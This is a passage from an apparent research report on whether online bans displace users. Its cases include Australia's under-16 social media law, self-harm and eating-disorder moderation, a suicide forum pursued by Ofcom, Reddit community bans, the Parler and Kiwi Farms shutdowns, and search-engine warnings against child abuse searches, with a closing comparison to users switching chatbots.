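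A child who watches videos without logging in is still using the same product, but a reduced version of it. One participant aged 10 to 12 said they could only view "as a guest, which is limited". That may well be less harmful than having an account, since a guest generally can't post or exchange private messages. But a child who has switched to an older sister's account doesn't get this protection.

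The survey found some growth in the use of services the law doesn't cover, but displacement may explain little of it. Use of Reddit also grew, by about half, even though Reddit was supposed to be removing children. The children were several months older by the second survey, and tastes change quickly at that age. The survey had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the law, and eSafety says it can't tell whether the shifts are displacement or ordinary fluctuation.

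The rise in messaging is just as ambiguous. It appeared only among girls, who used social media as often as before, so they seem to have added messaging rather than switched to it. Boys reported using social media less often. How often children used AI chatbots did not change significantly.

The survey found almost no sign of the move to obscure apps that the companies had predicted. At three months, 0.3% of the children had used Wizz in the previous four weeks, 0.2% had used 4chan, 0.1% had used Bigo Live, and none had used Yubo. In a sample of 803, these figures represent one or two children each, so the survey could easily have missed a small group, but it would have detected a large move to any of these apps unless the children were hiding it.

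Other surveys also found that most children stayed on social media. eNCA's *Australia teen social media ban has little impact* (2026) reports on a study in the British Medical Journal that surveyed more than 400 young people before the law and three months after. Use barely changed among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those aged 16 and over. If use among the younger teenagers would otherwise have risen as it did among the older ones, the law had a somewhat larger effect than the raw change suggests. The researchers found too little evidence to conclude that the law had a substantial early effect.

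AdNews' *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) covers a survey by the market research company Pureprofile, which found 78% of under-16s still on social platforms about six months into the ban. Pureprofile said children were switching to services such as YouTube Kids and Discord. eSafety's figures for YouTube Kids, 28.3% before the law and 29.1% after, show no clear increase in the first three months. The 78% is not clear evidence of a further fall from 81.5%, because the two surveys asked different children.

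### Children whom no platform challenged

Australia's results are weak evidence against displacement because most of the children had not yet encountered the restriction. Among those who still had an account at three months, 50.2% gave as a reason that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age (children could give more than one reason).

| Reason for still having an account | Share of remaining account holders |
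|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for their age | 50.2% |
| The account listed their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The age check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| Another way round the check, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% |
| Opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% |
| Used a VPN | 7.4% |

*Australia's Age Ban, Three Months In*, from the evaluation's academic partner, the Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center, emphasizes this failure by the platforms rather than teenagers getting around age checks. A child whose age no platform has checked hasn't evaded anything and has no new reason to move to another app. In the US, half of viewing time was already on sites that ignored the law, and those viewers had no new reason to switch either.

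Weak enforcement and displacement can both leave total use almost unchanged, but they call for opposite responses. Stricter age checks should reduce use if platforms aren't checking ages, but will send more children to worse services if children are already leaving for them. To tell which is happening, researchers need to look separately at the children who lost access.

Of the children who had an account before the law, about a third (34.7%) said a platform had shut one down because of it. The displacement share among these children would be the most useful number in the evaluation, but eSafety hasn't published it. Its later reports are due to compare children who kept their accounts with those who didn't. That comparison will need care because children who lose accounts may differ from the start, for instance by being younger or more honest about their age.

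The law may also have changed the risk for children who stayed. Among parents whose children were using social media, the share who didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. A child whose parents think the account is gone may find it harder to tell them about a threatening message. Most of the children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, which is unsurprising because few had stopped using the platforms.

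Enforcement appears to have tightened since that survey. Smalley (2026) reports in *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16* that Meta removed more than a million Instagram accounts and 477,000 Facebook accounts between December 2025 and November 2026. The total was about 750,000 in August, so Meta removed roughly half of the accounts after that. Some children had several accounts, so fewer than 1.5 million children lost one.

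eSafety scheduled further surveys for June and July 2026 and for November and December 2026, but Smalley's December report still relied on the three-month results. The later surveys should be a better test of displacement, because more of the children will have had an account taken away.

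## Self-harm and eating-disorder content on social platforms

Australia's law tries to keep children off social platforms, while the platforms themselves have more often tried to remove material that endangers children, especially posts that promote eating disorders or show self-harm. Yahoo took down more than 100 pro-eating-disorder sites in 2001, according to a 2018 news article carried by REDEF. Many people who post this material are ill themselves and want support as well as an audience, so removing it can take support away from the people the removal is meant to protect.

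### Instagram's blocked hashtags

In February 2012 the Huffington Post published an exposé of "thinspiration" blogs on Tumblr, which presented extreme thinness as a goal. By May, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had all announced plans to limit such content. Instagram stopped returning search results for some hashtags and put a warning in front of others, but neither step deleted the posts.

Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, used 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014 to study how the community responded after Instagram restricted some tags. They looked for altered spellings of those tags, such as "thyghgapp" for "thighgap". They then compared activity under the altered and original spellings, and looked at which other tags appeared on the same posts.

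The spellings became more elaborate over time. Participation and support for eating disorders were 15% to 30% higher in the communities that used them. Posts in these communities also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider eating-disorder community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016).

This is good evidence of circumvention, but weaker evidence that the restriction made anyone's condition worse. The people who learn a new spelling are probably the most committed, and they may already have been the most ill. If the milder users drifted away and the severe ones regrouped under a new tag, posts under that tag would look more severe even if nobody's condition had changed. The study followed posts, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations or show what happened to people who stopped posting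 after the block.

Blocking a hashtag might still protect a curious newcomer who doesn't know the current spelling. Instagram seems to have undermined this protection, because its search box suggested similar terms. Chancellor proposed replacing those suggestions with recovery-related terms. She also proposed leaving the tags searchable and showing links to help organisations to anyone who selected one. That would be a safer default and give users less reason to invent a new spelling.

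Some users later gave up hashtags completely. *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) describes people who avoided any text that would identify their posts as pro-eating-disorder. This makes the posts harder for strangers to find by searching, but also for moderators to find. According to the article, moderators struggle even with posts they can see because many are ambiguous, though in a few, users openly agree to send each other cruel messages as encouragement to starve.

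### Links between websites, and the help they carry

In *Online networks of eating-disorder websites* (2013), Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro argued that censorship changes how these sites connect to one another, possibly for the worse. In *Banning pro-ana websites?*, an earlier version of the argument, Casilli called this the "toothpaste tube effect", after the way squeezing a tube in one place pushes its contents elsewhere.

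The argument rests on network modelling. The researchers treated websites as points and the links between them as lines, then examined how the network changes when a host or a government removes some of the sites. Suppose 60 sites form three tight groups of 20, and five more general blogs link the groups to each other and to a health charity. If a host deletes those five blogs, more than 90% of the sites survive, but members of the three groups can no longer reach the charity by following links and hear mostly from each other.

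A model like this can show that removal could isolate people, but not that any particular person lost contact with a doctor or became more ill. Casilli and colleagues' published article is also only two pages long, and the journal classed it as comment. In line with the article's prediction, Smithsonian Magazine's *What Happened to ‘Self-Harm Blogs’ After Tumblr Banned Them?* reported that the number of eating-disorder blogs had not changed after the 2012 bans, although their make-up had. But the total could have stayed steady because the same bloggers moved, or because new ones replaced those who stopped.

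The other half of the argument is that these sites provide help worth keeping. *Sociability and support in online eating disorder communities* surveyed users of French- and English-language sites in 2011 and 2012 about whom they turned to for health support, online and in person. It concluded that the sites may offer advice and emotional support, even though some of them oppose medical treatment. Tubaro (2014), in *“Pro” ana?*, used the same argument to oppose an Italian proposal to jail or fine people who create such websites.

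Research on self-harm forums has found similar benefits, mostly in small samples. *Internet Pathways in Suicidality* (Durkee, Hadlaczky and colleagues, 2011) describes a study in which ten regular visitors to self-injury and suicide forums said they found empathy, fellowship and ways of coping there. Regular visitors are the people most likely to value a forum, since anyone it upset has probably left. *A Systematic Review of Social Media Use* includes one study in which users called a message board a significant source of support and another in which members treated self-harm as routine. The same conversation can offer support and make self-harm seem routine, so it is hard to remove harmful content without also removing support.

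*Conformity of Mental Illness through Content Moderation* (2020) argues that platforms press people with eating disorders to present an acceptable version of their illness. Someone who describes a relapse rather than recovery risks losing the post or the account, perhaps when they most need a reply. A person who stops posting for this reason may be worse off even if they never look for another site.

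### The 2019 ban on graphic images

Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm in February 2019. It let users keep milder images, such as healed scars, on their own pages but stopped showing them in search results and recommendations. Later that year it extended the ban to drawings and memes. The changes followed public anger over the 2017 suicide of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who had seen a great deal of such material on social media.

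In 2024 Instagram's owner, Meta, began hiding posts about self-harm and eating disorders from teenagers, even when a friend had shared them. It also moved teenagers into Teen Accounts, which have stricter settings by default.

The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity that campaigns for stricter regulation, has published one test of Meta's protections for teenagers. Its *MRF Newsletter* (2025) reports that 64% of the safety tools were ineffective and 17% worked as Meta described; the other 19% fell in between. The tools cover abuse as well as harmful content, so the 64% isn't a failure rate for self-harm filters alone.

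Testing a tool also doesn't measure whether teenagers saw less self-harm content after its launch. Meta's counts of the posts it removes don't show this either, because a rising count could mean better detection or more posts. The 2019 ban is especially hard to evaluate because it applied to all users, leaving no unaffected group on Instagram for comparison. The teenage settings depend on age, so researchers with access to Meta's records could compare what users see just before and just after they turn 18.

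For those who do leave, where they go probably matters. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) compared discussions of eating disorders on X, Reddit and TikTok. Users on all three expressed similar worries and looked for support in similar ways, but weaker moderation on X allowed groups to form whose members reinforced each other's pro-anorexia views. That suggests a relative harm above 1 for someone who moves to X from a more strictly moderated platform. But the comparison can't separate the effect of moderation from the effects of other differences between the platforms, and people who want pro-anorexia content may choose X because they expect to find it there.

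### A banned community becomes an independent forum

The clearest case of displacement began on Reddit. In March 2018 Reddit banned a volunteer-run community devoted to suicide for breaking its rules against promoting self-harm and specific methods, according to Das (2025) in *JMIR Mental Health*. A successor with the same name opened on its own website that month. Its stated purpose was to let people discuss suicide without the screening that large platforms apply.

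The new forum grew to tens of thousands of members and about six million page views a month, according to an Iowa Public Radio (2022) interview with Megan Twohey, one of two New York Times reporters who had investigated it. Nearly half the members were under 25. PBS's *Why a website with explicit directions for suicide remains active* adds that the site drew four times as many page views as the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's website.

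These figures show that the ban did not end the community, but we can't calculate a displacement share from them because they don't track what the original members did. Over almost four years, the forum must also have attracted many people who had never used the Reddit community.

Some of the banned community's members may have moved to a better community on Reddit. Since 2008, Reddit has had a separate peer-support community for people with suicidal thoughts. *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces* reports that it had more than 516,000 members and eight active moderators in February 2025. Its rules forbid trolling, promoting suicide and trying to make people feel guilty. Moderation is thin, with about 64,500 members per moderator, but the rules are meant to prevent harm and Reddit's own staff can step in.

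Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to protect British users from illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) found that the independent forum had no adequate system for preventing illegal suicide content or removing it quickly. The forum also gave users no easy way to report such content or complain. The people running it had pinned or reposted some of the illegal material, and some of that material had been there for years.

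Relative harm was therefore probably above 1 for members who moved from Reddit. How far above is uncertain, because Reddit banned the original community for the same kind of content. The fairest comparison may be with the same community if Reddit had kept it open under much stricter moderators, but nobody can observe that outcome.

### What is known about deaths

The Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) counts more than 130 UK deaths since 2019 by one method that the forum promotes. News reports often link the forum to these deaths, but some of those people may never have visited it. BBC News' *Bereaved families call for inquiry into government response to suicide websites* is more careful, referring to "the site and similar forums".

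The foundation also made a smaller but more direct count from 47 reports that coroners in England and Wales wrote because they thought action could prevent similar deaths.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| At least 45 | Deaths of people who had used the forum, identified by the New York Times |
| 27 | Deaths that the coroners' reports connect to any suicide forum, 2013 to 2024 |
| 32 | Deaths by the promoted method in the coroners' reports, 2018 to 2023 |
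| 12 of those 32 | Deaths of people known to have read about the method on a suicide forum |
| 133, later 164 | All known UK deaths linked to the method |

If the 12 out of 32 were typical, about 50 of the 133 people would have read about the method on a suicide forum. The true number could be much higher, since many coroners' reports don't include what the person did online. It could be lower, because coroners write these reports only for some deaths and may do so more often when a website was involved.

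These numbers don't measure how many deaths Reddit's ban caused. Most of the people who joined the forum were already vulnerable. Some might have died even if the community had stayed on Reddit, and others might have survived if no such community had existed. To attribute deaths to the ban, researchers would need to estimate what the same people would have done in both cases.

In *Association Between Prosuicide Website Searches Through Google and Suicide Death*, Kelsall and colleagues (2024) compared monthly US searches for prosuicide websites with suicide deaths from 2010 to 2021, allowing for a delay of up to three months. Among adults aged 25 to 64, suicide deaths were about 10% higher one month after searches reached 9 per 10 million than after a month with none. In their main model, searches were not significantly associated with total suicide deaths among people aged 10 to 24.

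In a check with a second kind of model, a link appeared for the younger group and disappeared for the adults, so the size of any effect is very uncertain. Even if the link had been stable, rising distress could have produced it by increasing both searches and deaths.

### What UK enforcement changed

The forum was the first service Ofcom investigated under the Online Safety Act. Over 15 months, the forum blocked British access in stages, usually after Ofcom or a charity had found a gap.

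| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Ofcom opened its investigation |
| 1 July 2025 | The forum blocked British internet addresses but showed visitors ways around the block, which it later removed |
| 4 November 2025 | Samaritans, a British helpline charity, gave Ofcom evidence that people in the UK could still reach the forum at a second web address |
| 13 May 2026 | Ofcom fined the provider £950,000, having found that registered British users could still log in without a VPN |
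| 20 July 2026 | Ofcom announced that the forum had closed that route and that no further legal action was available |

Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) says the "vast majority" of British users can no longer reach the forum, except those who use a VPN and a very small number of registered users for whom the block fails. Ofcom doesn't say how many former users gave up trying to reach it. When Pornhub blocked American states, most of the affected viewing time continued, probably through VPNs, and people strongly attached to this forum may be at least as persistent.

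The only available figure on continued use comes from the Molly Rose Foundation, which says more than 100 people in the UK were still using the forum at the end of 2025. Some may have lost access since then, because the forum still allowed logins without a VPN at that time. There is no matching figure for the months before the block, so we can't calculate a circumvention rate.

After Ofcom got the forum to block British users, it concluded that the forum was now meeting its legal duties. Ofcom could then no longer ask a court to make internet providers block the forum, because it can do so only while a site is breaking the law. *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that campaigners condemned Ofcom's decision. The Molly Rose Foundation had already warned that the forum might be blocking British users temporarily to avoid a permanent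 order.

A court order would probably have made little difference to determined users, because a VPN gets around a provider's block as well as the forum's own. It would mainly have been a safeguard in case the forum dropped its block. Ofcom looked for a way to get an order that would take effect only if that happened, but the Act doesn't allow one.

The fine has had less effect. The provider is based in the United States and had not paid by July, which isn't unusual. According to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), Ofcom's chief executive told MPs in October that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Act. Four of the sites had blocked the UK and three were still operating unchanged.

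Other companies may have achieved more by making the forum harder to find. Ofcom says the major search engines removed links to it after the investigation. In November 2024, a coroner had complained that a basic search turned up many such forums. Removing the links does little to stop existing members, who know where to go, but it should reduce the number of new ones. New members may still find it elsewhere. LBC, a British radio station, found that the forum had spread beyond its own website into gaming.

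### People who weren't looking

Most of the evidence so far concerns people determined enough to learn a coded spelling or follow a banned community to a new address. Many others see self-harm or eating-disorder content without looking for it, because a platform shows it to them. The article carried by REDEF describes research that found Instagram and Pinterest sometimes recommended more pro-eating-disorder content to users. At the 2022 inquest into Molly Russell's death, the coroner found that platforms had shown her some of the harmful material without her asking for it.

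People appear to come across self-harm content by chance more often than they search for it. Arendt, Scherr and Romer surveyed young American adults for a 2019 study of self-harm on Instagram. About four in ten had seen such content, and only around a fifth of those had searched for it. People may be reluctant to admit to searching, so the true share could be higher. Respondents who had seen the content were also more likely to report self-harm a month later, though this may be because people already at risk see more of it.

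Publicity can also lead people to look for self-harm content when they weren't already looking. *Internet Search Activity for Intentional Self-Harm Forums After a High-Profile News Publication* (Keyes et al., 2024) examines US searches around a 2021 news story that named a pro-suicide website. It uses searches from the previous six months to predict how many there would have been without the story.

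Interest in the site clearly wasn't fixed. In the week of publication, searches for it were 842% above the prediction, with a plausible range from 393% to 2,979%. Over the following six months, they stayed about 90% above their earlier average. Many of the people searching were presumably worried parents or curious readers, and the study couldn't measure how many visited the site or were at risk.

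A ban can also publicize the community it removes. Ofcom explains in *The decision making process on not naming the suicide forum* that it withheld the forum's name because publishing it could send more people there. Removing a community quietly may therefore cause less displacement than announcing the removal and naming the community.

The ratio of people who see self-harm posts by chance to people who seek them out can determine whether removing the posts reduces total harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that 800 people see such posts on a platform by chance and 200 seek them out. Each chance viewer suffers 1 unit of harm and each person who went looking suffers 5, for a total of 1,800 units. After the platform removes the posts, the 800 no longer see such content, but all 200 who seek it find similar content elsewhere.

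Even if every deliberate viewer moves to the new site, total harm falls unless that site is more than 1.8 times as harmful to them as the old one. If each deliberate viewer had suffered 20 units instead of 5, the limit would drop to 1.2, because those 200 people would account for most of the original harm. In general, the limit is 1 plus the harm to chance viewers divided by the harm to deliberate ones.

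Instagram's feed shows self-harm content to many people who didn't ask for it, so removing it there can do good even if the most determined users all leave. Far fewer people come across a dedicated suicide community by chance, so its limit is close to 1. If every member of the banned Reddit community had moved to the new forum, almost any increase in harm there would have outweighed the benefit of the ban. The ban could still have reduced harm if enough members stopped or joined a moderated support group, but nobody counted how many did.

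## Banning communities from Reddit and other large platforms

Nobody tracked where the members of Reddit's banned suicide community went, but researchers have done so for several other communities that Reddit closed. Reddit consists of user-run communities called subreddits, and its staff can close one without banning the people who posted there. Those users can keep posting elsewhere on Reddit, stop posting, or follow the community to another site.

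### How researchers follow people after a ban

Researchers look for identical usernames to recognise people on a new site. They find only some of those who moved this way, and the people they find tend to be unusually active. When r/The_Donald, a subreddit for supporters of Donald Trump, moved to its own website in 2020, researchers matched 8,651 people across the two sites by username, about a fifth of the new site's users. Those people had averaged 127 posts each on Reddit in the four months before the move, compared with 37 for all the subreddit's users.

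To account for ordinary turnover, researchers compare the banned community's members with similar people whose communities stayed open. Most studies also measure volume and severity separately, because a community can shrink and become nastier at the same time. Volume is usually the number of posts, and severity is often the share of posts that software rates as toxic, meaning rude or abusive enough to drive others out of a discussion. Toxicity is only a rough measure of harm, because a calm post that gives out a stranger's home address might get a low score.

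### People who stayed on Reddit

In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, where more than 150,000 subscribers mocked pictures of overweight people, and a smaller community devoted to racism against Black Americans. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) studied everyone who had posted at least five times in either community. It paired each person with a user of related subreddits who had a similar account age, number of posts and score from other users' votes.

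| | r/fatpeoplehate | Racist community |
|---|---|---|
| Members studied | 22,211 | 3,347 |
| Members who stopped posting on Reddit | 21.2% | 19.3% |
| Matched users who stopped posting | 10.5% | 15.7% |
| Fall in hate words, hand-checked list | 91% | 81% |
| Fall in hate words, automatic list | 82% | 59% |

The last two rows compare members who stayed with their matched users. The ban therefore caused about 11% of r/fatpeoplehate's members and 4% of the racist community's to stop posting on Reddit, and most of the rest stayed and used far fewer hate words. Hate speech did not rise significantly in the subreddits they moved to. Within a few weeks, copycat communities had died out or Reddit had closed them.

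The word lists came from the banned communities' own posts, so the researchers would have missed any new slang. Much of the fall in the use of the listed words probably came from members losing the place where they had used them. Even so, the abuse did not shift to other Reddit users.

Chandrasekharan and colleagues thought the ban had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful. They found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a lightly moderated imitation of Reddit, and concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem". But they didn't measure how much hate speech these users posted on Voat, so their view of the ban's wider effect is a judgement.

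Reddit closed about 2,000 more communities in June 2020. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular ones and compared their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the closures. Of these members, 15.6% stopped commenting, and the toxicity of those who stayed fell by 6.6%.

That study had no comparison group. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) added one, made up of about 17,000 users of three large general subreddits. Only about 2% of them left, so ordinary turnover explains little of the 15.6% departure rate. With the comparison group included, the estimated fall in toxicity shrank to 4.1%, or about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

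This is far smaller than the fall in hate words after the 2015 bans. One likely reason is that the 2020 studies left out what people had written inside the banned communities, so closing the worst communities did not count as an improvement. The members who left were also more toxic than those who stayed, and nobody tracked them on other sites.

About 5% of the users who stayed raised their average toxicity by more than 0.1, which is roughly 70% of the average level before the ban. Averages vary widely for people who comment rarely, but the researchers found the same pattern among users with steady, substantial activity. Across all users, 16% became both more toxic and more active, while 38% became less toxic and less active. The users who became more toxic therefore probably had a limited effect on Reddit as a whole.

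### Two communities that built their own sites

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, studied two communities that moved from Reddit to independent websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a community of men who blamed their looks for their lack of relationships, in November 2017, and stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting in February 2020. Leaders of both communities set up the new websites and organised the moves. The researchers collected posts from Reddit for the 120 days before each move and from the new site for the 120 days after it.

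| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People posting, before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People posting, after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts, before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts, after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |
| Immediate drop in daily posts | 55% | 73% |
| Immediate change in toxic share | +42% | Not significant |

The study's main finding on volume is an immediate drop in posts when the communities moved, measured against the earlier daily average. But total posts over four months fell by only 10% in the Trump community, and they rose by 15% in the incel community even though 87% fewer people posted there.

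The immediate drop is a better estimate of the move's effect than the two totals, because posting might have increased even without the move. r/Incels had been growing quickly, so it would probably have produced many more posts if it had stayed on Reddit. Posting on the Trump site surged after police killed George Floyd in May 2020, and the same might have happened on Reddit. The totals show how much material the new sites carried.

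Posts per person rose on both sites, mainly because heavy posters were more likely to move. But users who could be matched by username typically posted less than before, by about 43% in the Trump community and 31% in the incel community. The most active quarter cut their posting by around 75%.

But the move may have made some members more extreme. The 42% rise in toxicity comes from posts that mentioned the Trump community's favourite targets, with words such as "leftist" and "communist". Matched members also became about a third more toxic, so the departure of milder people can't explain the whole change. The Trump community's members also used "we" and "us" more often after the move, which the researchers treated as a sign of stronger attachment to the group.

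### Fewer posts, but worse ones

Multiplying volume by severity gives a rough answer to whether the Trump community's move reduced the total. Immediately after the move, daily posts were at 45% of their earlier average and the toxic share was 1.42 times as high:

0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64

The number of toxic posts would then have fallen by about 36%, assuming that the rise in toxicity applied to every post and that members didn't post more on other sites. To cancel out the drop in volume, the toxic share would have needed to reach 2.2 times its old level. The report's formula for total harm involves the same trade-off, with uses instead of posts.

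Using the four-month totals, posting volume is 90% of its old level instead of 45%, and the same calculation gives 28% more toxic posts. This figure makes the ban look worse than it was, because it includes the surge after Floyd's death and doesn't account for the gradual fall in the toxic share after its initial jump. But if a community stays more toxic while its volume recovers, the early reduction in toxic posts can disappear.

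Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ask whether it would be desirable for a community to post half as much while each user became 10% more toxic. The community would produce 45% fewer toxic posts, a clear gain if the harm comes from people reading abuse. If the main danger is that a few members will attack someone, the number of posts matters much less, and a smaller, more extreme group could be worse than a larger, milder one.

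### Who follows a banned community

How many people move depends heavily on the kind of community. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (Monti, Cinelli and colleagues, 2023) compared r/fatpeoplehate with r/GreatAwakening, which Reddit banned in 2018. Members of r/GreatAwakening believed in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal plotting against Trump. Many people from both communities joined Voat.

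| After the ban | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit and did not join Voat | 65% | 17% |
| Used both | About 15% | About 40% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 32% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | About 16% | About 10% |

The percentages are estimates because the researchers couldn't identify everyone who moved. They assumed that the unusual rise in new members of the matching Voat communities came from Reddit. Even so, the gap between the two groups is very wide. Most r/fatpeoplehate members seem to have treated mocking strangers as a pastime they could drop, whereas QAnon followers had a shared cause and were more willing to leave Reddit for it.

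On Voat, the toxic share of matched users' messages rose from 29% to 36% for the r/fatpeoplehate group and from 21% to 30% for the QAnon group. Most people posted less there than they had on Reddit. But QAnon followers who had left Reddit completely kept posting at nearly their old rate, so reduced posting did little to offset the rise in toxicity among them.

### When a whole platform goes offline

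Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021 because Amazon stopped hosting it after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) uses Nielsen's browsing panels, which are similar to Comscore's. The panels include people who only read or watch, who don't appear in studies of posts.

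The researchers compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe platforms, such as Gab and Rumble, but spent little or no time on Parler. They estimated how the shutdown changed the chance that a Parler user would visit each type of platform on a given day.

| Change in daily chance of a visit | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 percentage points | −17.6 percentage points |
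| Other fringe platforms | +10.9 percentage points | +15.9 percentage points |
| All fringe platforms together | No significant change | No significant change |

Parler users appear to have replaced it almost completely with other platforms. The samples are small, so a modest rise or fall in overall use could have gone unnoticed, and counting daily visits doesn't measure how long people stayed. The shutdown also came during intense political conflict. Still, the result is very different from that of the r/fatpeoplehate ban, after which most members stayed on Reddit. Parler's users had already chosen a fringe platform, and several similar ones were open.

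Parler later tightened its own rules, which resembles a safer default more than a shutdown does. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) reports that toxicity then fell among existing users, although they shared more links to questionable sources. Some users had moved to Rumble, Gab and Telegram, so the drop in toxicity on Parler doesn't show whether the total across platforms fell.

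### The return of Kiwi Farms

An independent forum can be harder to remove than a subreddit because its owner keeps a copy of everything and can look for another host. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) studies an attempt to shut down Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members publish private information about people and harass them. In August 2022, a member used a false report to send armed police to the home of a Canadian transgender activist, who then led a campaign for technology companies to stop serving the forum.

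Cloudflare, which protected the forum from attacks meant to overload it, withdrew on 3 September. Other companies followed, and the forum went completely offline on about 18 September. Members moved to its Telegram channels within hours or days, but there was no significant shift to its main rival. The forum was back on 27 September. A second shutdown in late October lasted a week, and members returned quickly again. By then, the campaigners had largely stopped posting about it.

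By the end of 2022, daily posts and active users had fallen to about half their earlier levels. Vu and colleagues report that 87% of casual users left, while half of the core members stayed. Both figures are based on everyone who had posted since 2013, including people who had lost interest years before the shutdown, so the drop in daily activity is a better measure of the shutdown's effect.

The publicity also attracted people. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold when Cloudflare withdrew, and almost 1,500 apparent newcomers posted by the end of the year. Their posts were more than twice as toxic as usual for about the first two weeks, then became more like everyone else's.

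### Whether anyone was safer offline

Halving activity on a harassment forum does not necessarily halve the harassment. The most persistent members were the most likely to stay, and just one of them can make a false police report. Vu and colleagues wanted to measure the effect on victims but had no suitable data on complaints or police reports.

Some evidence links activity on fringe platforms to events offline. *Temporal Analysis of Misinformation on Parler* (2023) describes earlier research in which Parler activity in a US county predicted later right-wing unrest there, while unrest did not predict later activity. This makes it less likely that people were simply posting about unrest that had already happened. But local anger could have caused both, and the finding doesn't show what a ban would do.

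Parler's six weeks offline could provide a better test. Researchers could compare unrest in counties where many people had used Parler with unrest in similar counties where few had, before and during the shutdown. Because many users moved to other platforms, the comparison would measure the effect of losing Parler, not of losing fringe social media altogether.

### Why other members matter

People go to a community for the other people in it, so anyone who moves needs others to move too. Members of the QAnon group moved together unusually well and tended to talk to the same people on Voat as they had on Reddit. The presence of opponents can matter too. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) studies Gettr, a right-wing alternative to Twitter. It compares Gettr users whom Twitter had banned with similar users who still had Twitter accounts. The banned users were more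 active on Gettr and more likely to stay. The researchers suggest that far-right users may stay on Twitter partly for the chance to argue with opponents.

Influencers depend on other people even more, because their audience may not move with them to another platform. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that bans reduced the attention influencers received across the internet. But other accounts may replace them. *Explaining Twitter’s inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that after Twitter removed accounts, the right-wing commentators who remained made up a larger share of the content studied, and their tweets spread 88% more. The audience can therefore get similar material without leaving Twitter.

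People can switch chatbots without anyone else moving with them, whereas a new forum with ten members may not be worth visiting. The share of users who moved elsewhere after Reddit's bans therefore probably underestimates the share who would switch if a chatbot shut out a group of users, at least when a similar product is easy to find. Services such as Character.AI are a partial exception, because users also go there for characters that other people have made.

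Chatbot users also lack some of the help that banned communities get. r/The_Donald's moderators had a replacement site ready months before the ban and kept a link to it at the top of the subreddit. Someone who loses a chatbot usually has to find a substitute alone or through strangers' recommendations, and may give up before finding one.

The rise in toxicity may not carry over to chatbots either. Toxicity can rise on a new forum because moderation is weaker, but also because committed members spend more time with each other. A person who switches chatbots doesn't join a more extreme group, so the change in risk depends mainly on how the new chatbot behaves and how much they use it. Researchers can test the chatbot's behaviour before anyone switches.

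## Search engines and warnings against child abuse material

A search engine that declines a query is the closest older parallel to a chatbot that declines a request. The dominant search engine shows a warning instead of the results the user wanted, and the user can easily switch to a rival. Google and Microsoft first showed such warnings on a large scale in 2013, to people searching for sexual images of children.

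### The 2013 blocks

In July 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, called on Google and Microsoft to act. In November they announced that they were removing abuse material from their indexes, filtering results and showing warnings for certain searches. A year later, Google's warnings covered 100,000 variations of wording, according to The Irish Times' *Child sexual abuse searches cut by Google changes*. Immediately after the November announcement, IT Pro's *Google and Microsoft search blocks won't halt spread of online child abuse* reported industry observers' view that the measures would have little impact, because criminals often turn to the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through software such as Tor, which hides their identity and location.

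In *Web-based child pornography*, the computer forensics researcher Chad Steel (2015) measured the effect with Google Trends, a public tool that tracks the popularity of searches over time. Steel compiled 72 English-language queries, keeping only those for which at least 75% of related searches were clearly aimed at abuse material. Between July 2013 and the summer of 2014, the average volume of these queries fell by 67%. Searches for adult pornography held steady, so a general decline in pornography searches on Google does not explain the drop.

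Steel then checked the same queries on Yandex, a Russian search engine that had not introduced similar measures, and found that searches neither rose nor fell. They would have fallen if demand had collapsed everywhere and risen if Google's users had switched to Yandex. Yandex had few users outside Russia compared with Google, so even a small part of Google's lost searches should have produced a visible jump. A general fall in demand could have hidden an influx from Google, but the two would have had to cancel out closely for a whole year.

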